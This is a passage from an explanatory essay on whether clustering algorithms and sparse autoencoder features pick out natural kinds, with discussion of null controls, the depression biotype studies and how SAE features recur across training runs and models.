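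The shortcut can also go wrong. If the centres start on the two left-hand corners of the original rectangle, each is grouped with the corner to its right, and the procedure stops at the top–bottom split with a W of 16. Users normally run k-means from many starting positions and keep the best result, but restarting cannot show that the corners of a rectangle are not two groups.

### Two theorems about grouping

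A better algorithm might seem to be the answer. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no algorithm can meet three conditions that each look reasonable, a result that Li (2022), in *Clustering Nature at Its Joints*, brings to bear on the debate about natural kinds. Kleinberg treated a clustering algorithm as a function that takes the distances between two or more points and returns a division into groups. His conditions were:

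- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- **Richness:** for every possible division of the points, some set of distances would produce it.
- **Consistency:** the groups do not change if points in the same group move closer together (or stay put) and points in different groups move further apart (or stay put).

The proof can be short. By richness, some set of distances puts all the points in one group, and by consistency, any set of smaller distances does too. Also by richness, some set of distances puts every point in its own group, and by consistency, any set of larger distances does too. So for any dataset, the algorithm must return one group if the distances are scaled down enough, and all separate points if they are scaled up enough. But scale invariance requires the same answer both times, which is a contradiction.

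An algorithm can satisfy any two of the conditions. One simple method repeatedly joins the nearest points, and which condition it fails depends on when it stops. It fails richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance. Anyone who chooses an algorithm therefore gives up at least one condition, and ought to have a reason for giving it up.

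The theorem doesn't imply that there are no groups in the world, or that algorithms can't find them. Almost any method will separate two tight clumps that lie far apart. The consistency condition is also open to doubt. Suppose ten patients form one loose group, and then draw together into two tight groups of five. A sensible algorithm would report the change, but consistency forbids it. Li discusses how the conditions might be relaxed, and later theorists have found weaker versions that are compatible. (The statistician Christian Hennig argues on other grounds that there is no single true clustering.)

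Kleinberg's theorem takes the distances as given, while the physicist Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling" theorem, from the 1960s, concerns where they come from. If belonging to any possible set of n objects counts as a property, there are 2<sup>n</sup> properties, and any two objects share 2<sup>n−2</sup> of them. With two ducklings, A and B, and a young swan, C, there are eight properties. A and B share two, membership of {A, B} and of {A, B, C}. A and C also share two, membership of {A, C} and of {A, B, C}. By this count, a duckling resembles the swan as much as the other duckling does.

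So things have no overall similarity until someone counts some properties more than others, which was the trouble with phenetics. Some ways of counting can still be better than others. The theorem gives "is either A or C" the same weight as "has webbed feet", much as Goodman's riddle treats "grue" and "green" as equals. Li imagines a "Periodic Table of Doorknobs", which sorts the elements by whether they occur in doorknobs. That might help a manufacturer, but it wouldn't have helped Mendeleev predict undiscovered elements. Chemistry provides the evidence that atomic number is a better property to sort by, and a clustering algorithm has no access to that evidence unless a chemist chooses the measurements.

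### The dispute over what the algorithm contributes

Philosophers disagree about how much the algorithm contributes to a successful grouping. Mollema (2024) reconstructs the main exchange in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*. In 2023, David Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms "or something very much like them", whether these run on a computer or in a brain. He rejected the stronger view that natural kinds are whatever clustering would find in ideal conditions, because nobody knows whether every kind is computable.

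Tom Sterkenburg objected that whether an algorithm finds kinds depends on the distance measure someone chooses before it starts. He concluded that the claim that algorithms can find kinds is trivial. Watson replied that every learning algorithm needs such choices, including algorithms that learn from labelled examples, and that if none of these choices count as part of the algorithm, hardly anything is left to call an algorithm. He also thought it odd to accept that natural kinds exist yet deny that any clustering algorithm could ever identify one.

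Sterkenburg's other objection was that clustering has no clear standard of success. When an algorithm learns from labels, its predictions can be checked against the labels of new examples. A clustering has no labels to match, and Kleinberg's theorem seems to rule out an ideal method. Watson answered that the theory is still immature and that some standards are already testable, such as whether clusters are stable and generalise to new data. Mollema also thinks Sterkenburg asks too much, because whether a group is a natural kind is an empirical question that an imperfect algorithm can help to answer.

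Mollema also criticizes Watson's conclusion that clustering, or something like it, is an essential part of any effort to identify natural kinds. He objects that Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is so broad that almost any mental process resembling clustering would make the claim true. He also doubts that everyday grouping finds natural kinds, since people call many liquids "water" that contain much besides H<sub>2</sub>O. He therefore thinks Watson should drop the word "natural" and claim only that people identify kinds this way.

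The history of science supports parts of both positions. Rayleigh found argon by weighing gases. Watson could say that noticing two groups of weights was something like clustering, but this is the looseness that Mollema complains about. Woese and Fox, however, did find the Archaea in a table of similarities, so it does seem that clustering can pick out a kind. They succeeded largely because they had good reasons for choosing ribosomal RNA, which is Sterkenburg's point. HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from a supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, suggests more modestly that algorithms construct clusters and somebody else has to establish that a cluster is a kind. This fits both cases. Watson seems to accept it in practice, since he wants other methods to corroborate clusters, for example by checking whether patients in different subtypes survive for different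 lengths of time.

### What a sparse autoencoder rewards

SAEs have an objective of their own. Let x be an activation, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction of it, and z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>m</sub> the strengths of the features in the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z<sub>1</sub>| + |z<sub>2</sub>| + … + |z<sub>m</sub>|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers hope that features which match real divisions, or which the network uses, will also reconstruct the activations with the lowest total of the two.

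The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds need not match the concepts a network represents. Suppose a network represents two concepts by directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept incurs a penalty of 2λ, where λ is the weight on the sparsity penalty. An SAE with a single feature pointing halfway between the two can reconstruct the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the two concepts nearly always occur together, the training objective therefore favours the blended feature, even if the network represents the concepts separately.

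The features an SAE finds also depend on its design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out which inputs can activate a feature in three popular designs. In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, a feature is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. The TopK design keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. It suits concepts that differ in direction and all take up the same number of dimensions.

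Some concepts in language models don't have the shapes that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume. Models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions, whereas truth may need only one. Other features depend on an activation's size as well as its direction. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can use more features for one concept than for another, but have trouble with concepts that can't be separated by a flat boundary. TopK SAEs handle some of those better, but they use a fixed number of features for each input, which doesn't suit a mixture of simple and complicated concepts. In experiments on artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions, and that a new design built for both difficulties recovered some of them. Changing an SAE's design can therefore add or remove candidate kinds while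 the language model stays the same.

Even when the shapes are right, a good reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the true features were equally common, three of the designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features; one found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

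When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. TopK's success in the easier test may also have depended on setting it to use the right number of features at a time, which nobody knows for a real language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another artificial test in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50.

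### N-rays and null controls

Researchers can't check findings about real patients or real networks against a known answer, as they can with artificial data. They can still run null controls, as Rayleigh and Ramsay did with chemical nitrogen. If a control gives the same result as the real data, that result is not evidence for the structure in question.

N-rays are a famous example. René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced the rays after detecting them by eye, as a slight brightening of a faint light in a dark room. Many other scientists reported seeing the effect, and Blondlot measured how far an aluminium prism bent the rays. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904, he secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings stayed the same. In another demonstration, a steel file was supposed to give off N-rays that helped an observer see a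 dimly lit clock. Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood, which should have given off none, and the observer still reported seeing the clock better.

The swap removed the supposed source of the rays, and taking out the prism disabled the instrument. The observers' expectations stayed the same both times, and they turned out to be enough to produce the results. Most physicists soon lost interest in N-rays.

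### The depression biotypes

Psychiatrists have long suspected that depression is several disorders under one name. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, reported four subtypes, or "biotypes", based on brain scans. They found the subtypes in 220 patients and checked them in another 92, all with active, treatment-resistant depression. For each patient, they measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together, which gave about 35,000 numbers. They kept the roughly 178 that correlated best with the patients' symptoms.

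The researchers then used canonical correlation analysis to find a weighted sum of the brain measurements and a weighted sum of the symptom scores that correlated as strongly as possible, and then a second such pair. They plotted each patient by the two brain sums and ran a clustering algorithm on the points. A division into four groups scored best. The groups had different symptom profiles, and Drysdale and colleagues reported that group membership predicted which patients in a sample of 154 would respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

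In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues repeated the procedure on 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both, and added the missing null controls. They selected 150 of 37,675 brain measurements and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 with symptoms. They then shuffled the symptom scores among the patients and repeated the whole procedure, including the selection of measurements, 1,999 times. The first correlation was at least as high as the original in about 64% of the shuffled runs (p = 0.64). A standard test that ignored the selection step gave p < 0.0001. When they fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the patients and tested them on the rest, the average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

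The evidence for the clusters was no better. Dividing the Dutch data into three groups gave the best score on a measure that compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. That measure can't be calculated for a single group, so it could not have shown that there was only one. As a control, Dinga and colleagues drew artificial samples of 187 points from one bell-shaped distribution with no groups in it, and clustered them the same way. Scores as good as the real one were common (p = 0.45), and a second measure gave a similar result (p = 0.19). Leaving out one patient could also change the results considerably.

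This doesn't directly refute the original study, because the Dutch patients were less ill, some were in remission, and they had filled in a different questionnaire. A failure to find clusters in 187 people also can't show that none exist. The original result had some independent evidence too. Drysdale and colleagues had assigned the 92 extra patients to biotypes from their scans alone, and the symptom profiles were much the same as before. Dinga and colleagues accept that this would not have happened without some real relationship between scans and symptoms.

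But a relationship between variables does not show that people fall into separate groups. Sorting adults into "tall" and "short" would predict their shoe sizes quite well, including in new samples, even though height varies continuously. The original study did not test whether its patients came from a single continuous distribution. The biotypes might well be divisions of a continuum. If so, doctors could still use them to choose treatments, but they would not be four separate disorders.

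### Testing clusters on the data that defined them

Studies of cells often have a similar problem. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, cluster the cells, and then test which genes differ between the clusters. The test assumes that the groups were chosen without using the measurements, but the clustering algorithm groups cells by those measurements, which makes the clusters differ. A gene can therefore differ significantly between clusters, and look like a marker of a new cell type, even if all the cells are of one type.

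An example with one gene shows the size of the error. If the measurements from 100 cells all come from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, splitting the cells at the middle gives an upper half that averages about 0.8 above the centre and a lower half that averages about 0.8 below it. An ordinary test would find a difference of roughly 13 standard errors between the halves, which is usually treated as near certainty, even though all the cells are of one type. With more cells, the result would look even stronger.

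Holding back half the cells doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to assign those cells to the clusters. The obvious way is to use the same genes, which makes the clusters differ again. Statisticians have developed two better remedies. Lucy Gao, Jacob Bien and Daniela Witten worked out one of them for hierarchical clustering. Their test considers only datasets that lead the algorithm to the same clusters, and calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would appear among them if the true averages were equal. In the bell-curve example, the baseline then includes the difference that the algorithm itself creates.

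The other remedy, count splitting, divides the measurements instead of the cells. A gene's activity is measured by counting RNA molecules, so a computer can randomly assign each counted molecule to one of two tables. Both tables include every cell. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the random errors in the two tables are independent, so a biologist can cluster the cells with the first table and test the genes with the second. Counts that vary more than this need a modified version of the method, and a poor estimate of the extra variation can bring back some of the error.

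Neither remedy distinguishes a cell type from a continuum. If cells mature gradually, early and late cells differ in average gene activity, and a valid test should detect this difference wherever the algorithm divides them. The same limit applies to a simpler safeguard, keeping some kinds of data out of the clustering. A later study, *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, formed its groups from brain data alone and then compared their symptoms, test performance and response to treatment. That avoids the circularity, but groups cut from a continuum could differ in all those ways too.

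### Random networks and random dictionaries

The counterpart of Wood's block of wood for an SAE is a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each one in the usual way. They then tested whether a model could use the description to tell which marked words activated the feature.

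In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A further control shows why. When Heap and colleagues replaced the numbers that represent each word in the trained model with new random noise every time the word appeared, scores fell almost to chance. A random network still responds to the same word in much the same way each time, and any particular word is rare, so an SAE can find features that stand for single words. The descriptions of those features are accurate, but they describe patterns in the text, not anything the network has learned.

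The features did differ in a way the scores didn't capture. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. The scores also didn't always overlap. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in their one-layer model. An earlier study of networks trained on chess games also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations.

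Korznikov and colleagues disabled the instrument instead, as Wood did when he removed the prism. They trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 models, but prevented parts of each SAE from learning. In one version, the features' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the SAE could learn the directions, but random settings largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move only within a limited angle of their random starting points.

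The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstruction, and 0.88 against 0.90 on whether descriptions of their features predicted when the features were active. They also matched fully trained SAEs in a test that edits one fact in a model, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same. These results are the basis for the paper's claim that random baselines match trained SAEs.

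The soft-frozen version was only partly random, though. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which let them turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in the Gemma model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the limit leaves room for a great deal of learning. The SAE could also learn when each feature should be active.

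The stricter versions did worse, scoring 0.58 and 0.60 on reconstruction and about 0.6 on editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training. Only about 30% of the features with random activation settings had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Learning therefore made a clear difference on these measures.

Sparse probing separated them less well. This test picks the single feature that best tracks a given concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well that feature predicts the concept. In one comparison, the SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, while guessing would score 0.50. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any common concept by luck. A researcher who searches a dictionary for a feature that fits a favourite concept, and reports only the best match, could find a match by luck in the same way.

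### What passing a null control leaves open

A null control rules out only the explanation built into it. Dinga and colleagues compared their patients with a bell-shaped distribution. If the real data had followed a long-tailed distribution, with many mildly ill people and a few severely ill ones, a large enough sample could have failed to match the bell curve even though it contained no groups. A better control would have included the tail but no groups. Such a control is often hard to build because the researcher has to know which features of the data can occur without groups.

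A null control also doesn't show where a real structure comes from. Two tight clusters caused by two hospitals' different scanners would easily beat any control without clusters, and would pass count splitting or its equivalent, because the difference between the scanners is real. Researchers need another control for this, such as scanning the same people on both machines.

If a feature scores better than features from a random network, that is evidence that training produced it. The feature could still blend two concepts or reflect something the network represents but never uses, and it might not match any kind in the world.

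## Whether the candidate recurs across runs, data and methods

For most of the nineteenth century, scientists argued about whether atoms and molecules existed, since nobody could observe one. *Atoms* (1913, English translation 1916), by the French physicist Jean Perrin, helped to end the argument. It described thirteen ways to work out Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (32 grams of oxygen, for example). Three came from Perrin's own experiments on Brownian motion, the constant jittering of microscopic grains in a liquid. He measured how the grains thinned out with height, how far they drifted and how much they turned. Other methods used the blue of the sky, the light from hot bodies and the helium that radium gives off. The answers ranged from about 6.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 7.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

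Each calculation relied on assumptions that could have been wrong. But if there were no molecules, there would have been no reason to expect a theory of scattered sunlight and a theory of floating grains to give similar numbers. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, compares the methods to witnesses, whose matching stories are convincing only if they did not copy one another or take bribes from the same person. So the argument depends on the methods being independent, because thirteen calculations that shared one false assumption could all have agreed on a wrong number. Coko adds that the agreement was numerical, which makes luck a poor explanation, and that Perrin could explain the results that seemed to conflict with it.

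Even Perrin's methods weren't completely independent. His experiments on height and drift gave about 6.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 6.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which are closer to each other than to the modern value. Both calculations used the radius of the grains, so an underestimate of the radius would have made both answers too high. Philosophers disagree about how much the agreement between his results contributed to the case for molecules. According to Coko, Robert Hudson thinks Perrin had one very reliable method, the height experiment, and used it to check the others. Bas van Fraassen denies that Perrin established the existence of molecules.

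Recurrence is the same type of evidence. The easiest test for an SAE is to retrain it with a new random seed, the number that sets its random starting values. This resembles repeating one of Perrin's experiments with a new batch of grains. Using new data, a new method or a new model would be a harder test.

### How researchers match features

Feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in another, because the order of the features is arbitrary. Researchers therefore compare their directions. Each feature has two: an encoder direction, which determines which activations switch the feature on, and a decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The usual measure for two directions u and v is cosine similarity:

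cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest way to find a feature's partner is to take the most similar feature in the other dictionary, but several features may then end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching prevents this. If d<sub>k</sub> is the direction of feature k in the first dictionary, and π(k) is its partner in the second, the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing π with the largest total similarity:

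Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(d<sub>k</sub>, d′<sub>π(k)</sub>)

Suppose A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6, because the other pairing totals 1.0.

The algorithm gives every feature a partner, however poor the match, so researchers also set a minimum cosine similarity, usually 0.7. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never reach it. But matched features may not be identical, since a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them. Two features that each reach 0.7 with a third can even be at right angles to each other.

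The choice of matching rule affects the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity to the closest feature, the share of features whose closest feature exceeds 0.7, and the share that pass a stricter test, which requires the encoder and decoder directions to lead to the same partner and both similarities to exceed 0.7. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, applies its matching procedure to two dictionaries of random directions as a null control.

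### Changing only the seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the strict rule with a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 features each shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

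Many of the unmatched features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A clear description therefore doesn't show that a feature will recur. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

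The overlap also depended on the SAE's settings. It fell with larger dictionaries and with more features used at a time, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features recurred.

An average can't show which features are reliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and estimated a separate probability of reappearance for every feature:

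p̂ = (other runs that contain a match) / (other runs)

A feature counted as reappearing in another run if its closest decoder direction there had a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation more often than descriptions of the stable ones did.

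The unstable features still followed a pattern. Their directions tended to lie in much the same part of the activation space in every run, and that part had fewer dimensions than the stable features took up. Individual features can differ between runs even when the part of the space they lie in recurs, just as two people can describe every point on the same flat sheet of paper using pairs of axes drawn at different angles.

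Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 32 dimensions. They created 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions and 20 that lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Here the plane is a better candidate than any one feature in it. The experiment shows that the explanation is possible, but they point out that it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

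With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Stability was still informative, because it collapsed when the SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random parameters, even though descriptions of those features could score well.

### Data, sparsity and crowded features

A feature can also depend on how much data the SAE was trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features on up to 500 million activations. They compared the smaller runs with the largest under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. For one TopK-like design on the model Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched was 2% with 5 million activations, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For a ReLU design, it rose from 28% to 47%.

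With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, so it was a poor sign of whether the features would change. The matching procedure could also mislead. One feature responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner in the larger run. But the partner responded to mathematical formatting and code, and the average similarity was below 0.2. Lack of data can't explain the whole difference, because two full-length runs with different seeds would also learn somewhat different features.

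The number of features that an SAE may use at once, k, can matter even more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M for each of three values of k, with 8,192 features per dictionary. They called a feature stable if its decoder direction had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. About 64% of features were stable when k was 64, 56% when it was 128, and 3% when it was 256. Most features never became active when k was 256, but even among the others, only about 16% were stable. A researcher's choice of k could therefore determine whether they conclude that most of this model's features are reproducible or that hardly any are.

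Lim and colleagues also tried to predict stability from a single run. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they could use crowding to identify the stable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% using how often the feature was active and 50% by guessing. Combining six such measures raised this to 87%.

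This surprised the researchers, who had expected isolated features to be the ones that every run would find. The matches do seem to be the same features, rather than nearby directions that features in crowded areas matched by accident. Features and their matches were usually active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

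### The atomic theory of features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that beneath all this variation there is a single correct dictionary. (Kleinberg is the computer scientist who proved the impossibility theorem about clustering.) They call its entries atoms. Their postulate is that for every text x, the list of numbers f(x) that a model produces satisfies

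f(x) = A z(x)

A is a table with M columns, one for each atom's direction, and z(x) lists how strongly each atom is present. The strengths are never negative, and at most K are above zero for any one text. M is the size of the dictionary and K is its description length.

There are usually far more atoms than dimensions, so different combinations of atoms might add up to the same activation. The postulate rules this out by requiring that, for some fixed γ above zero,

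‖A v‖ ≥ γ ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. Two descriptions that use up to K atoms each can differ in at most 2K places. If they differ at all, this condition guarantees that they produce different activations.

The uniqueness theorem concerns a rival dictionary that also reproduces f exactly and meets the same condition. Let it have m directions and use at most k of them for any text. Suppose too that every set of K atoms occurs together in a wide enough range of proportions. Then:

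- If m = M and k = K, the rival is the atomic dictionary with its entries in a different order.
- No rival can have k smaller than K.
- A rival with m smaller than M must have k of at least 2K.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. That takes "sidewalktree" plus another invented word, "nosidewalk", so keeping "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been simpler.

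The theorem shows that there is only one efficient set if the postulate holds, not that atoms exist. The requirement that every set of K atoms occurs together is also hard to meet. A text about beagles is always about dogs, so an atom for beagles could never occur without one for dogs.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom, and their reconstructions are only approximate. The recovery principle, the second main theorem, covers this situation. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from the most common to the rarest. T(m) is the sum of the shares for every atom after the first m:

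T(m) = p<sub>(m+1)</sub> + p<sub>(m+2)</sub> + … + p<sub>(M)</sub>

A dictionary of size m recovers atom i, to whatever accuracy one chooses, if

p<sub>i</sub> ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C depends on the accuracy but not on m or M. An atom has to be common compared with all the atoms left over once the dictionary is full. A larger dictionary leaves out fewer atoms, so it recovers the same common ones and some rarer ones. The theorem assumes that training gets close to the best possible reconstruction, that the SAE uses the right description length, and that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. Another theorem allows for pairs such as dogs and beagles.

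### Testing the atomic theory

The theory predicts that many features in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one trained on the same data. Peng and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on about 90 million texts, and matched decoder directions one-to-one with a threshold of 0.7. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of the features for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they instead compared which texts activated the features, the figures were 60% and 66%.

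Dictionaries trained on different data should also share the features that appear often in both datasets. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text, and found that any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their features. As a control, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Its directions mostly did not match at all, and the highest overlap was 15%, so similar data alone can't easily explain the SAEs' agreement. However, some of the collections overlapped, and one contained all the others, so not every comparison involved new data.

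The last prediction is that a large enough dictionary will contain both broad categories and the narrower ones within them. In tests on the first letters of words, on cities and on species, the largest dictionaries did best at every level from broad to narrow. Whether a broad or a narrow feature is the better candidate is a separate question.

These results support the theory but don't test it precisely. The recovery principle guarantees very little in practice. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary 32 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about six times as many. The theory therefore predicts that "many" features persist, but it doesn't predict the observed 70%. The share that persisted also depended on the settings, falling from 73% to 59% when Peng and colleagues let the small Gemini dictionary use 128 features at a time instead of 32.

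### Why 70% and 30% can both be right

Paulo and Belrose's 30% is compatible with the claim that about 70% of features persist, because the 30% is a share of a much larger dictionary. For Gemini, 2,974 of the 4,096 features persisted. Those would fill only about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072 entries, and the other 98% could change completely without affecting the result. Thirty percent of 131,072 is about 39,000 features, which could easily include a reliable core.

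The results of changing only the seed show the same pattern:

| Study | Model | Features per dictionary | What had to match | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | Decoder, one-to-one | 87% across two runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M (k = 64) | 8,192 | Decoder, closest feature | 64% in all three runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder, closest feature | 52% in at least 95% of runs |
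| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | Decoder, one-to-one | 55% across two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 42% across two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 30% across two runs |

The rows differ in several ways, so they don't isolate the effect of size. But Peng and colleagues changed little besides size between their two rows, and the overlap fell from 87% to 55%. They therefore reproduced both the instability and the persistence. Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule probably lowers their own figures further.

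Under the atomic theory, the pattern arises because small dictionaries hold mostly common atoms, which every run finds, while larger ones add rare atoms that runs find less reliably. In Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries, common features were much more likely to persist. The evidence from language models fits the theory less well. Lim and colleagues found that frequency was a weak predictor of stability, and Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched features that were active more often than the shared ones. The theory may suit embeddings of whole texts better than the word-by-word activity inside a language model, on which Peng and colleagues have not yet tested it.

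The theory also implies that recurrence across seeds isn't enough to identify an atom. Peng and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary often blends atoms into "molecules", such as one direction for "pet" and "dog" together. Neighbouring directions can be similar because they contain the same atom. On this account, some of the crowded features that Lim and colleagues found so stable might be molecules, which would recur in every run with the same dictionary size but split into separate atoms in a larger dictionary.

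### Agreement between different models

A feature that recurs in another model is less likely to be an accident of one network's training. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, so a network trained on either might come to represent that world.

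Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether the pictures a vision model treated as most similar had captions that a language model also treated as most similar. Agreement was greater for more capable language models, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers left open whether that was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, holds that very different minds will learn to use the same summaries of the world, because the structure of the world makes those summaries useful. The temperature and pressure of a tank of gas affect things far away, for example, but the exact positions of its molecules make almost no difference.

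Wentworth and David Lorell later gave two conditions for such a summary. Suppose Λ is a hidden quantity behind the observations X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>n</sub>. First, once someone knows Λ, one observation should reveal almost nothing about the others. Second, it should be possible to work out Λ, at least approximately, after leaving out any one observation. The bias of a bent coin meets both conditions if the observations are a thousand flips. "This is gold" might meet them for measurements on many samples from one bar. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two agents make the same predictions about the observations, and each uses a quantity that meets both conditions, then each quantity approximately determines the other. The proof assumes that the agents have such quantities, so it can't show that a particular SAE feature is one.

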